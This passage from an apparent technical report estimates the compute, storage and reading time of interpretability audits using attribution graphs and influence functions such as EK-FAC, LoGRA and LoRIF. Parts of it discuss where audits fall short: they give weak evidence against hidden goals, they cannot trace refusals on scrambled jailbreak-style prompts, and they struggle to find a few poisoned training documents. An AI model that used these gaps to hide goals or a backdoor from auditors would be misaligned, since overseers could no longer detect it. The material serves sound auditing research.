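where I is the identity matrix. By default, pruning keeps the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that carry about 98% of what is left. This typically removes nine nodes out of ten and leaves one edge in 500.

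A researcher does most of the remaining work. They look at passages that activate each feature, name the feature, and merge features that play the same role in the prompt into a "supernode". The acronym graph has three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, so the researchers merged them. They tried to automate the merging, for example by clustering features with similar decoder vectors, but no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed.

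Finally, the researcher changes some features in the original model and checks whether the effects match the graph. Suppressing the "Digital" group weakened the features for saying "DA", as predicted. The computer runs each test, but a person has to choose the features, the layers and the strength. Reversing the activation of the feature for saying "A" as the second letter barely affected the output until the researchers made the change five times as strong.

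The FLOP counts below are rough estimates for a model with 2 billion weights and a transcoder with 2 million features. The reading time comes from Lindsey and colleagues.

| Step | Who does it | Cost for a 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model | Machine | 2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs |
| Find active features | Machine | 5 × 10¹¹ FLOPs |
| Freeze attention and normalisation | Machine | Negligible |
| Backward pass from each target | Machine | 10¹⁵ FLOPs |
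| Prune | Machine | Under 10¹² FLOPs |
| Group and interpret features | Human | 1–2 hours if the method works |
| Test by intervention | Human design, machine execution | 2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per test, plus human time |

Suppressing a feature and checking only the next feature in the graph is a weak test. If the graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a word, then suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B, because the test uses the same frozen attention and linear connection as the graph. Checking whether C and the output also change is more informative. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed every feature in turn across 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect. This complete check requires one forward pass per feature, which is about as much computation as building the graph.

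### Thousands of backward passes

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 88 active features per token on average, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 235. At 100 active features per token, a 50-token prompt has 5,000 active features, and its attribution graph needs about 5,000 backward passes.

A backward pass that computes gradients for activations but not for weights takes about 2 FLOPs per weight per token, the same as a forward pass. With 2 billion weights and 50 tokens, one pass takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, and 5,000 passes take 10¹⁵. An H100 running at half its theoretical speed would take two seconds. Multiplying the gradients by the decoder vectors adds less than 1%.

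This estimate is only good to an order of magnitude. The frozen backward pass skips the MLPs, which hold most of the weights, so the true FLOP count is probably lower, but GPUs seldom reach half their theoretical speed on such small jobs. Even so, the 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs needed to train the CLT for Gemma 2 2B would be enough to generate several hundred thousand graphs of this size. Generating many graphs can still take a lot of compute, which is why Ameisen and colleagues limited their graph evaluation to 260 prompts.

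Compute grows linearly with the number of active features. A longer prompt has more of them and also makes each backward pass longer, so doubling the prompt's length roughly quadruples the compute. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), whose open-source library *circuit-tracer* makes these graphs, warn that the matrix of edges also becomes prohibitively large. The table extends the example to longer prompts, assuming four bytes per edge and ignoring the extra compute that attention needs on long texts.

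| Prompt | Backward passes | FLOPs | H100 time | Edge matrix | H100 time with at most 5,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 5,000 | 10¹⁵ | 2 seconds | 0.1 GB | 2 seconds |
| 1,000 tokens | 100,000 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 13 minutes | 40 GB | 40 seconds |
| 5,000 tokens | 500,000 | 10¹⁹ | 5.6 hours | 1 TB | 3 minutes |

At 5,000 tokens, fewer than 40 full graphs would use as much compute as training the transcoder. The last column shows the saving from adaptive construction. The software starts at the output and works backwards, rather than computing every edge and then discarding most of them. At each step it estimates which unexplored nodes influence the output most, runs backward passes from those, and updates the estimate. It stops after a set number of nodes. With a fixed limit, compute grows in proportion to the prompt's length rather than its square, but the graph is less complete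 because the software counts influence from unexplored nodes as unexplained.

Model size is less of an obstacle. A transcoder is often much larger than the model it explains, but circuit-tracer keeps the decoders on disk and loads them as needed, so it needs little more memory than the model alone. Hanna and colleagues have tested the library on models with up to 14 billion weights.

### Hours of reading

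A pruned graph often still contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. At 30 seconds per node, examining 300 nodes would take two and a half hours, plus any time spent on the edges.

Pruning more of the graph leaves less to read but more unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a completeness score, the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes that doesn't come from errors or pruned nodes, weighted by each node's influence. For another acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes and gave a score of 0.70. Raising the score to 0.87 took 236 nodes.

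Anthropic's published estimates of how long it takes to read a graph differ somewhat. Lindsey and colleagues write that, when the method works, a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, though validation can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a few hours per circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words. The two publications came out on the same day, so the higher figure may include validation.

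With a success rate of about a quarter, there are about three failed attempts for each successful explanation. If a reader recognises a hopeless graph after ten minutes, the failures add half an hour, and a successful explanation takes 1.5 to 2.5 hours in total. If failures take as long as successes, the total is four to eight hours, or 12 if "a few hours" means three.

If a specialist's time costs $100 an hour, the four to eight hours of reading behind one successful explanation cost $400 to $800. Computing the four graphs costs less than a cent at $2 per H100-hour, so generating them faster would save an auditor little money. Training the CLT for Gemma 2 2B costs about $420, roughly as much as one successful explanation. Training the larger hypothetical transcoder would cost $550,000, which is as much as reading would cost for about 700 to 1,400 successful explanations.

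These figures probably make the method look better than it is. The readers had developed the method and chosen the prompts, and they counted a case as a success if they found the result satisfying. They also estimate that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

An auditor who spends these hours and finds nothing learns little. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found no problem in a model, that would be only very modest evidence that the model is safe, since the method could easily have missed the relevant computation. The method is therefore less useful for ruling out a hidden goal than for explaining a known oddity.

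### Automating the reading

Birardi and Paulo automate the grouping and naming of features. A language model picks out the main concepts in the prompt and writes a few similar prompts, called probes, that vary those concepts. The software records where each feature is most active across the probes and uses fixed rules to assign it to a named group. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" goes into a Texas group. One that peaks on words such as "is" or "the" just before "capital" goes into a group for saying "capital". Because the rules are fixed, a researcher can trace any assignment to a specific threshold and correct it.

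On Gemma 2 2B, the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas produced a graph with 1,182 features. The pipeline put 458 of them into eight groups, which together had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human-made version of the same graph used 21 features in five groups, with a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. The automatic version accounts for more of the computation but leaves over 20 times as many features to check.

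The researchers tested the groups by suppressing the features of one entity, amplifying those of another, and checking whether the model's answer switched. They ran 44,596 interventions in four domains. As controls, they used random sets with the same number of features in each layer, and sets of highly influential features chosen without regard to meaning. In the test on state capitals, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of 49 states, the random sets for none, and the influential sets for six, even though the influential sets had more total influence than the automatic groups. This is good evidence that the groups' meaning matters, not just the number or influence of their features.

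The automatic groups' lead over random sets was much smaller in two of the other three domains. For questions about the founder of the company behind a product, automatic groups succeeded on 41.7% of swaps and random sets on 7.6%. The automatic groups also had more chances, because the researchers counted the best of seven combinations of groups for each swap, whereas the random control had three attempts. In both cases, the researchers could adjust the strength of the amplification after a miss. The default of using all the groups together was the best choice for only 15% of the state pairs, so the headline success rates depend on searching for a combination when the desired answer is already known.

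All four domains also use the same kind of fixed question template, in which one fact leads to another, so the researchers knew in advance to look for an input, an intermediate step and an answer. An auditor studying an unexplained refusal would have no such template, and a person would still have to decide what the groups represent.

Shabalin and Piotrowski automate a different part of the work, choosing which neurons to inspect. To study expressions of distress in Gemma 3 27B, they used a graph built from the model's own neurons and had Claude Haiku keep only the candidates related to apology and distress. This can save researchers from opening hundreds of irrelevant nodes, but only if they already know what to look for. A filter for distress will discard an unexpected cause unrelated to distress, so it works better for examining a hypothesis than for finding one.

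### Behaviours that cost more or defeat the method

Freezing attention makes the calculation simple but removes part of the explanation. The graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the interesting part, which is that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt".

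The same problem occurs with multiple-choice questions. When Haiku correctly chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph linked the answer to the letter B in the prompt but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. The researchers found three features that mark correct answers by investigating manually, but they could only guess at much of the mechanism. They describe the graphs as essentially useless in many such cases. Intervention tests with frozen attention can't reveal the omission either. Birardi and Paulo let attention vary in their tests, which makes their positive results more convincing.

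Explaining attention would add to the cost. How strongly one position attends to another depends on pairs of features, one at each position. If each position has 100 active features, there are 10,000 feature pairs for a single attention head and a single pair of positions, and there are many heads and many pairs of positions. Hanna and colleagues point to more recent work that adds sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features, for attention or the residual stream. These also have to be trained, so part of the extra cost would be fixed.

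Large reconstruction errors also defeat the method, because an error node has no inputs and no interpretation, so a path that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so they couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal. Auditors are often interested in such strange prompts, which differ most from the transcoder's training text.

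The software can detect this failure before anyone reads the graph, so an auditor could set aside graphs with low replacement scores and spend fewer hours per successful explanation. The score doesn't measure how well a graph explains attention, because it counts a direct link from the earlier "Sally" to the output as fully explained.

Sometimes the cause of a behaviour is a feature that stayed inactive. For example, when Haiku recognises a name, its "can't answer" features switch off, so a graph of active features doesn't show them. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people. Explaining one output this way requires at least two graphs, and somebody has to think of a suitable comparison.

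General claims about a behaviour need still more prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active in all of them. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the contexts. Larger transcoders made this worse, since their features were more specific. A reader therefore can't simply reuse one prompt's feature groups for the next. At one to two hours each, twelve readable graphs take 12 to 24 hours.

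Researchers can instead study the connections between features independently of any prompt. This worked for two-digit addition, where they could restrict the analysis to features active on at least ten of the 10,000 possible problems. But in general, many of the strongest connections link features that are never active together, so they have no effect on the model. Weighting connections by how often their features are active together removes much of this noise, but it can also hide cases where one feature keeps another inactive.

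Long reasoning traces combine several of these difficulties. Graphs for every token of a 1,000-token trace would take at most 11 H100-hours to compute with the limit of 5,000 backward passes. Reading each graph separately would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, about six months to a year of full-time work. The reading would take less time in practice because neighbouring graphs overlap and an auditor would select only the important tokens, but choosing those tokens requires some idea of where the model made its decision. Anthropic expects that scaling to traces of thousands of words will require improving both the method and how people make sense of its results, perhaps with help from AI.

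## Influence functions that recompute training gradients

Influence functions need far more computation per question than attribution graphs, because they compare the model's answer with thousands or millions of training passages. The amount depends mainly on how many passages the search covers and how many questions share that search.

### Three costs in one formula

Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so the Hessian can have directions with zero or negative curvature, and its inverse is then undefined or misleading. Grosse and colleagues therefore use the Gauss-Newton Hessian G, an approximation whose curvature is never negative, and add a small constant λ, called damping, in every direction. The influence formula becomes

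influence of z ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Approximating G is a fixed cost. Multiplying the query's gradient ∇f(θ) by the inverse of G, called "solving" for the query, is a marginal cost. The auditor also needs the gradient ∇L(z, θ) of every candidate passage z, which is the sweep described earlier. The auditor solves once for the query and then takes the dot product of the result with each training gradient, because starting with the training gradients would require a solve for every passage.

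LiSSA, an older method, needs no upfront computation. For each query, it approaches the solution in small steps, often thousands of them, and each step takes at least as much compute as a gradient. EK-FAC moves most of that computation into a fit that all queries share.

### Fitting the curvature

Take one weight matrix with M inputs and P outputs. It has MP weights, so its part of G has (MP)² entries. For M = 4,096 and P = 16,384, plausible sizes for a model with 7 billion weights, that is 4.5 × 10¹⁵ numbers. EK-FAC avoids storing them by using the structure of the gradient. For a single token, the gradient of the matrix is the product s aᵀ, where a is the input vector and s is the gradient with respect to the output. The procedure has four steps:

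1. Run sample text through the model, draw each next token from the model's own predictions, and compute the gradients. Average aaᵀ and ssᵀ to get two covariance matrices, A (M × M) and S (P × P).
2. Find the eigenvectors of A and S. Taken in pairs, they define MP directions in the space of weights, and EK-FAC treats the curvature along each direction as independent of the others.
3. Run text through the model again and measure the average squared gradient along each direction. These values replace the eigenvalues that A and S alone would imply.
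4. For each query, rotate its gradient into these directions, divide each component by the measured curvature plus λ, and rotate back.

The first three steps make up the fit and assume that layers don't interact and that a and s are statistically independent. The second assumption is doubtful, so step 3 measures the curvature directly. Grosse and colleagues fit only the MLP weights and treat attention as fixed, so they probably miss some influence.

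The auditor has to store the eigenvectors, which take M² + P² numbers, and the MP measured curvatures. Relative to the matrix itself, the overhead is

(M² + P² + MP) / MP = M/P + P/M + 1

For P = 4M, a common ratio in MLPs, the overhead is 0.25 + 4 + 1 = 5.25. The matrix in the example has 67 million weights, so its fit consists of 352 million numbers. A square matrix has the lowest overhead, 3. For their largest models, Grosse and colleagues saved memory by dividing each layer's curvature into smaller blocks, which adds another approximation.

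Good evidence supports fitting the curvature. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) finetuned GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text, removed 300 training examples and finetuned it again. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Perplexity was 22.15 after random removals, 22.45 after removing the examples with the highest plain gradient dot products, which ignore curvature, and 23.05 after removing those that EK-FAC ranked highest. Accounting for curvature therefore tripled the increase over random removal, though on a model with only 124 million weights.

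### Searching the corpus

Once the fit is done, solving for a query (step 4) takes, by calculation, about as much arithmetic for the example matrix as computing its gradients for 27 passages of 512 tokens. The sweep takes far more compute. Grosse and colleagues estimated that sweeping a whole pretraining corpus would cost millions of dollars for the models of 2023, as much as pretraining.

The keyword filter described earlier reduces the candidates to 10,000 passages per query. Grosse and colleagues estimated that, for most queries, they would have to scan about 5 million unfiltered passages to find ten at least as influential as the filter's top ten. By this measure, the filter finds strong influences with 1/500 of the gradients.

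The filter also biases the results, because it can only return passages that share words with the query. Larger models tend to draw on passages that are related in theme but not in wording, and the filter excludes these. For the shutdown question, the top filtered passage was a comic dialogue between the organs of a chronically ill body, rather than the scene with Hal. When two queries produce different lists, the auditor can't tell whether the model relied on different data or the filter selected different candidates.

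In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead select candidates by similarity of meaning, converting each document to a vector and taking the query's nearest neighbours. In one test, a 3-billion-weight model claimed that fortune cookies originated in China, and the most influential Wikipedia article explained that they are not a Chinese tradition and that a very similar cookie existed in 19th-century Kyoto. The researchers present the article's relevance as a success, but it is weak evidence because the selection step had already favoured articles on the same topic.

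Query batching avoids this bias by searching unfiltered text for many queries at once. Each query gradient is as large as the weights it covers, so holding many of them in memory is difficult. Grosse and colleagues compress the query gradient for each matrix to rank 32, which means storing it as a sum of 32 products of two vectors. For the example matrix, this takes about a hundredth of the space, so 100 queries need roughly as much memory as the weights. The compression causes negligible error in the scores. Loading full-size training gradients from disk takes longer than recomputing them, so saving them for later queries would not help.

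Even with batching, a shared sweep of the whole corpus would take too much compute. Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million passages, only a fraction of the pretraining data, and acknowledge that they probably missed some passages more influential than any they found.

### Eighty questions to two models

Ruis and colleagues applied batching to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They fitted EK-FAC to each on 100,000 pretraining documents, then searched 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, or about 2.5 billion tokens. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 that required mathematical reasoning. The researchers could make only one pass over the documents, so they had to hold every query gradient in memory at once, which limited them to about 80 questions. Fitting EK-FAC involved estimating more than 300 billion numbers, but they describe the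 document gradients as the bottleneck.

They do not publish the cost, so the table estimates it, assuming 6 FLOPs per weight per token for a gradient and an H100 running at half its theoretical speed. The fit needs two passes over its documents. If all weights are in matrices like the example, building the covariances and measuring the curvatures multiplies the arithmetic of those passes by about 2.6, which the table includes. The table leaves out the dot products with the queries, which could add about a quarter to the arithmetic of a sweep for 80 queries.

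| Step | Documents | 7B, H100-hours | 35B, H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit EK-FAC | 100,000 | 6 | 31 |
| Sweep shared by all queries | 5 million | 60 | 300 |
| Each query's share of that sweep | – | 0.75 | 3.7 |
| Filtered search for one query | 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| Sweep of a corpus of 1 trillion tokens | 2 billion | 23,000 | 117,000 |

At $2 an hour, the fit and the sweep for the 35B model cost about $660, or $8 per question. A single question would still cost nearly $660. As with transcoder training, real runs are likely to be slower.

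Interpreting the results also takes work. Ruis and colleagues examined the top 500 documents for each query, or 80,000 query-document pairs across the two models. Reading them all at one minute each would take more than 1,300 hours, so they had a larger language model look for answers in the documents and checked its hits by hand. For the 7B model, the answer appeared in the top 500 for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the 35B model, the figures were 30% and zero. On reasoning questions, documents that influenced the answer to one problem tended to influence answers to others of the same type, and many of them showed how to solve the problem, for example with code for calculating a slope. The researchers conclude that the models had learned procedures rather than retrieving answers.

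A sample of the corpus is enough for that kind of conclusion because many documents demonstrate the same procedure, but it is much less useful for finding one particular document. If a model trained on 1 trillion tokens, a document that occurred once would have about a 1 in 400 chance of appearing in a random sample of 2.5 billion tokens. An auditor who suspects that a few poisoned documents caused a behaviour would need either a filter that can recognise them or the full sweep in the last row.

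Even a complete search would rarely find a single passage that caused the model's answer. An influence of 1 means that one more copy of a passage would multiply the probability of that answer by about 2.7. Grosse and colleagues plotted the highest influences for eight queries and found none above 1 and few above 0.1. In their 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. The top 20 passages are therefore examples of what shaped the answer, and deleting them might change little.

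### Paying for accuracy

EK-FAC's assumptions introduce an error that fitting on more data cannot remove. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, reduce it by doing more work for each query. Their method, ASTRA, starts from EK-FAC's solution v and improves it repeatedly:

v ← v − α (Ĝ + λI)⁻¹ [(G̃ + λI) v − ∇f(θ)]

Ĝ is the EK-FAC fit, G̃ is a fresh estimate of the curvature from a small batch of data, and α is the step size. The bracket measures how far v is from solving the equation. ASTRA uses the fit only to choose a good direction for the correction, so errors in the fit slow convergence but don't determine the final solution. In the researchers' experiments, ASTRA needed a few hundred iterations, whereas methods without the EK-FAC fit can need thousands.

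Wang and colleagues tested the predictions by retraining models on different subsets of the data. The rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes was around 0.5 in many settings. Averaging the predictions over several models trained with different random seeds often raised it to 0.6. On a convolutional image model, the averaged predictions reached a correlation of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Averaging is practical for small models, but for a large language model it would require repeating pretraining several times.

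ASTRA's iterations add proportionally less compute when the search takes more. Suppose a query needs 300 iterations, each using 32 passages, and each passage takes twice as much compute as a gradient. Together the iterations take as much compute as 19,200 gradients, which is 0.4% of a sweep over 5 million passages for a single query. If 80 queries share the sweep, each query's share is only 62,500 gradients, and the iterations add 31% to that. If the search is filtered to 10,000 candidates, the iterations take almost twice as much compute as the search.

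### Paying through sampling

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the fit altogether. They take many small training steps from the finished model, adding random noise to each one and using a penalty to keep the weights close to their trained values. Along the way, they record the model's loss on every candidate passage and every query. The influence is then

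influence of z on query q = −Cov(loss on z, loss on q)

If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, giving z more weight in training should also lower the loss on q.

The method needs no curvature estimate and little extra memory, but each draw (a recorded set of weights) requires a forward pass over all the candidates and queries. Kreer and colleagues conclude that EK-FAC is more efficient when many queries share its curvature fit, and that sampling is more efficient when there are few queries. Their comparison assumes that EK-FAC recomputes the training gradients for every query. Batching the queries avoids this, so the comparison overstates the compute EK-FAC needs.

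The number of candidates matters at least as much. A forward pass takes about a third as much compute as a gradient. Assuming 1,000 draws and 32 passages in each training step, sampling for 10 queries against 500 candidates takes as much compute as about 200,000 gradients, less than half of what it takes to fit EK-FAC on 100,000 documents. The two methods use the same amount of compute at roughly 1,500 candidates. At 5 million, sampling would use about 300 times as much as the EK-FAC fit and sweep together. The auditor also has to repeat the sampling for later queries unless they keep every draw, so even with 500 candidates, EK-FAC takes less compute in total by the third batch.

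Sampling has a clearer advantage when the auditor wants to know which training token influenced which token of the answer, because it scores all pairs in one run. EK-FAC can divide a score among the tokens of a training passage, but it needs a separate query for each token of the answer. Kreer and colleagues report that their sampling method predicts the results of retraining about as well as the best classical influence functions. They also warn that the sampling may not converge properly on neural networks and that there is no rigorous way to choose its settings, although the results were stable across a wide range of settings.

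### When the fit is the main expense

In a large search, the curvature fit takes a small share of the computation. By the estimates in the table, that share is about 9% in a study like that of Ruis and colleagues, even though they made only one sweep. The fit takes as much computation as the gradients for about 520,000 passages, so it exceeds the computation for the auditor's searches until they have covered that many passages in total. With filtered searches of 10,000 candidates each, this takes 52 questions.

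Bao and colleagues measured both parts on a small language model. Fitting EK-FAC took 1.17 hours, and scoring 500 candidates for one query took 3.6 seconds. The fit therefore takes as long as scoring 588,000 candidates, or 1,176 such queries. This agrees with the estimate above partly by luck, because their model had only about 1.6 million weights and they fitted EK-FAC on 10,000 batches of 32 sequences, over three times as many as Ruis and colleagues used. The timings also reflect details of the code, since the plain gradient dot product requires less arithmetic but took longer, at 5.8 seconds.

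In the same measurements, conjugate gradient, an iterative method that needs no fit, took 914 seconds per query, so EK-FAC took less total time, including its fit, for five or more queries. LiSSA took 1.25 hours for a single query, longer than the EK-FAC fit.

Finetuned models may need two fits. To trace a finetuned model's answer back to its pretraining data, Bao and colleagues fit the curvature separately on the pretraining data and the finetuning data. Ruis and colleagues skipped the second fit by assuming that finetuning has no curvature to correct for. When Bao and colleagues tested whether influence scores could identify the sentences that state a given fact, two fits worked better than one when damping was weak, but the difference was small when damping was stronger. Two fits of the size in the table would take as much compute as gradients for about a million passages, or about a fifth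 of the compute for the sweep over 5 million.

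## Influence functions that store training gradients

An auditor who expects more questions can avoid repeating the corpus sweep by saving the gradients the first time. Full-size gradients take longer to load than to recompute, so the auditor has to compress each one before saving it. The resulting gradient index holds a compressed gradient for every training passage. When a question arrives, the auditor compresses the question's gradient in the same way and compares it with every entry.

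In the earlier formula for batches of B questions, the auditor paid for the sweep S with every batch. An index moves S into the fixed cost, alongside the curvature fit F, and the total becomes

C(K) = F + S + ⌈K/B⌉ R + K q

R is the cost of reading the whole index from disk once, and the index is worth building only if R is much smaller than S. The index also takes up disk space for as long as the auditor keeps it, so the storage cost grows with time even if nobody runs a query. Compression discards information, so the answers may be worse.

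### Compressing a gradient from both sides

A standard way to shorten a long vector is random projection. Multiplying two vectors by the same random matrix gives shorter vectors whose dot product is roughly the same as before. For gradients, the random matrix itself is the obstacle. To shrink the gradient of a model with 8 billion weights to about 4,000 numbers, it would need 128 TB, according to Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*

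Their method, LoGRA, instead uses the structure that EK-FAC relies on, in which a weight matrix's gradient is a sum over tokens of products s aᵀ. LoGRA shrinks the input a and the output gradient s separately, using two small matrices:

R_out (Σ s aᵀ) R_inᵀ = Σ (R_out s)(R_in a)ᵀ

The computation on the right never forms the full gradient. If each side shrinks by a factor of f, the gradient shrinks by a factor of f². With f = 128, the gradient for the 4,096 by 16,384 example matrix from the previous section shrinks from 67 million numbers to 32 × 128 = 4,096. For the model with 8 billion weights, the projection matrices take about 1 GB rather than 128 TB. LoGRA then estimates each layer's curvature from the compressed gradients and inverts it directly.

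Choe and colleagues report that LoGRA achieves up to 6,500 times the throughput of EK-FAC on a Llama model with 8 billion weights and a dataset of 1 billion tokens. A gain that large can only apply to answering queries after the gradients are on disk, because LoGRA still has to run the model over every passage once.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) indexed a complete, though fairly small, pretraining corpus. They pretrained a model with 8 billion weights on 160 billion tokens and indexed all 365 million passages with a related method, TrackStar. Each entry has 65,536 numbers, so the index would take 48 TB at two bytes per number. At 6 FLOPs per weight per token, the gradient pass needs about 4,300 H100-hours, or $8,500 at $2 an hour. This is half of what training took, because training went through the corpus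 twice. Spread over the 5,415 factual questions in their test set, the cost of the gradient pass is about $1.60 per question.

TrackStar's setup depends partly on the questions. Without a correction, the top results tended to be passages that resembled the wording of the question template, so Chang and colleagues mix gradients from the questions into the curvature estimate. This reduces the weight of whatever the questions have in common. An auditor who moves to a new kind of question has to redo this estimate but can keep the stored gradients.

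An auditor who only wants to know where a model could have read a claim can use BM25, a keyword ranking used in search engines, which has a far lower fixed cost than TrackStar. BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact in question, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to give the answer when it trained on them again.

### Low-rank storage and truncated curvature

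Finer projection (a smaller f) gives better answers but requires a larger index. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) makes finer projection practical by adding two approximations to LoGRA.

The first approximation stores each compressed gradient as a sum of c products of two vectors, usually with c = 1. At f = 16, the example matrix's compressed gradient has 256 × 1,024 = 262,144 numbers. With c = 1, the two vectors have only 256 + 1,024 = 1,280 numbers, less than a third of what LoGRA stores at f = 128. A single product is a crude approximation, capturing about 31% of the gradient's squared size in the MLP layers of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, and 55% for Apertus-70B, an open model ten times as large.

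The second approximation simplifies the curvature. In the example, LoGRA would need a matrix with 262,144² entries, or 69 billion numbers, for one layer's weight matrix. LoRIF uses a truncated singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the r directions along which the training gradients are largest, and ignores the curvature in all others. For OLMo-3-7B, r is 256. The influence score becomes

score = (1/λ) [g_q · g_z − Σ σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + λ) (vᵢ · g_q)(vᵢ · g_z)]

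Here g_q and g_z are the compressed gradients of the query and the passage, vᵢ is one of the r directions, σᵢ measures how large the training gradients are along it, and λ is the damping. The first term is the similarity between the two compressed gradients, and the sum subtracts the part that comes from directions shared by much of the training data. The fraction is close to 1 when σᵢ is large, which removes almost all of that direction's contribution, and close to 0 when σᵢ is small, so leaving those directions out changes little.

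### Time against quality and storage

Li and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using 233,000 training sequences of 512 tokens and 487 held-out sequences as queries. They measured how well each method predicts the results of retraining. They drew 100 random halves of the training data, trained five models on each half and recorded how well these models predicted each query. They then forecast these results by adding up each method's influence scores for the sequences in each half. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between forecast and outcome, averaged over the queries. It is 1 if the forecast ranks the halves perfectly and about 0 if the forecast is uninformative.

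| Method | Preparation | Time for 487 queries | Gradient or curvature storage | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 7 hours | 20 hours | 2.1 GiB | 0.39 |
| LoGRA, f = 8 | 37 minutes | 211 seconds | 575 GiB | 0.31 |
| LoRIF, f = 4, c = 32 | 6 hours | 287 seconds | 511 GiB | 0.34 |
| LoRIF, f = 4, c = 1 | 48 minutes | 26 seconds | 17 GiB | 0.21 |
| LoRIF, f = 16, c = 1 | 18 minutes | 3 seconds | 4 GiB | 0.14 |

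LoGRA takes less time than EK-FAC both to prepare and to answer queries, so there is no break-even number of queries between them. LoGRA answers a batch about 340 times as fast, but it stores over 270 times as much data and predicts retraining less well. The training set has 119 million tokens, or roughly half a gigabyte of text at four bytes per token, so LoGRA's index is more than a thousand times as large as the text it describes.

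Recomputation may not need to take as long as EK-FAC's 20 hours. LoGRA also computes gradients for every sequence, and its pass over the same sequences took 23.5 minutes, including writing the results to disk. EK-FAC took about 50 times as long. It has to handle full-size gradients, but Li and colleagues don't break down the 20 hours, and better software might shorten them considerably.

Most of the quality gap seems to come from compressing the gradients rather than storing them. When the researchers kept the fine projection (f = 4) and the truncated curvature but stored the compressed gradients without the low-rank step, the LDS rose to 0.39, almost level with EK-FAC. That index occupied 2,298 GiB, and a batch took 26 minutes. Curvature matters even more, since plain dot products on the same 575 GiB of gradients that LoGRA uses scored only 0.06.

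Reading from disk takes 96% of LoGRA's 211 seconds. The GPU is mostly idle, so the marginal cost depends more on disk speed than on the GPU. An auditor with several fast disks in parallel would get answers sooner from any of these indexes, and would gain less from switching to a smaller index.

### Break-even between two indexes

LoRIF usually takes longer to prepare than LoGRA but less time to query, so Li and colleagues calculate how many query batches it takes for LoRIF's total time to fall below LoGRA's. The last column below converts their result to individual queries.

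| Model and LoRIF setting | Queries per batch | Preparation, LoGRA / LoRIF | Time per batch, LoGRA / LoRIF | Break-even, batches | Break-even, queries in full batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, low storage | 487 | 16 / 18 min | 16.4 / 2.93 s | 8.9 | 4,300 |
| OLMo-3-7B, higher quality | 1,000 | 68 / 72 h | 782.1 / 469.7 s | 46.1 | 46,000 |
| Apertus-70B, efficient | 1,000 | 180 / 186 h | 1,087.9 / 222.5 s | 25.0 | 25,000 |
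| Apertus-70B, higher quality | 1,000 | 180 / 200 h | 1,087.9 / 843.8 s | 295.0 | 295,000 |

For OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF takes 4 hours (14,400 seconds) longer to prepare but saves 782.1 − 469.7 = 312.4 seconds per batch. It makes up the extra preparation time after 14,400 / 312.4 ≈ 46.1 batches, so its total time is lower from the 47th batch onwards.

Each batch requires one full reading of the index, and so does a single question. Li and colleagues report the same 211 seconds for LoGRA on GPT-2 with 487 queries and with 1,000, which is consistent with this. An auditor would break even after roughly 46 questions if they arrive one at a time, or 46,000 if every batch is full.

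The break-even numbers are also less precise than they look, because each depends on a small difference between two long preparation times. Across four LoGRA settings on OLMo-3-7B, preparation took 67 or 68 hours, with no clear trend. An error of one hour in the difference would change the break-even number by 11.5 batches.

Answer quality and disk space, as well as time, can be reasons to choose LoRIF. Large models can't feasibly be retrained to test a method, so the researchers use the tail-patch score that Chang and colleagues introduced. They give the finished model one more training step on the passages that a method ranks highest and measure how much more likely the original answer becomes. On OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF scored 0.99% and LoGRA 0.55%, and LoRIF's index was less than half the size of LoGRA's. An auditor for whom either quality or disk space matters could reasonably choose LoRIF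 for a single batch.

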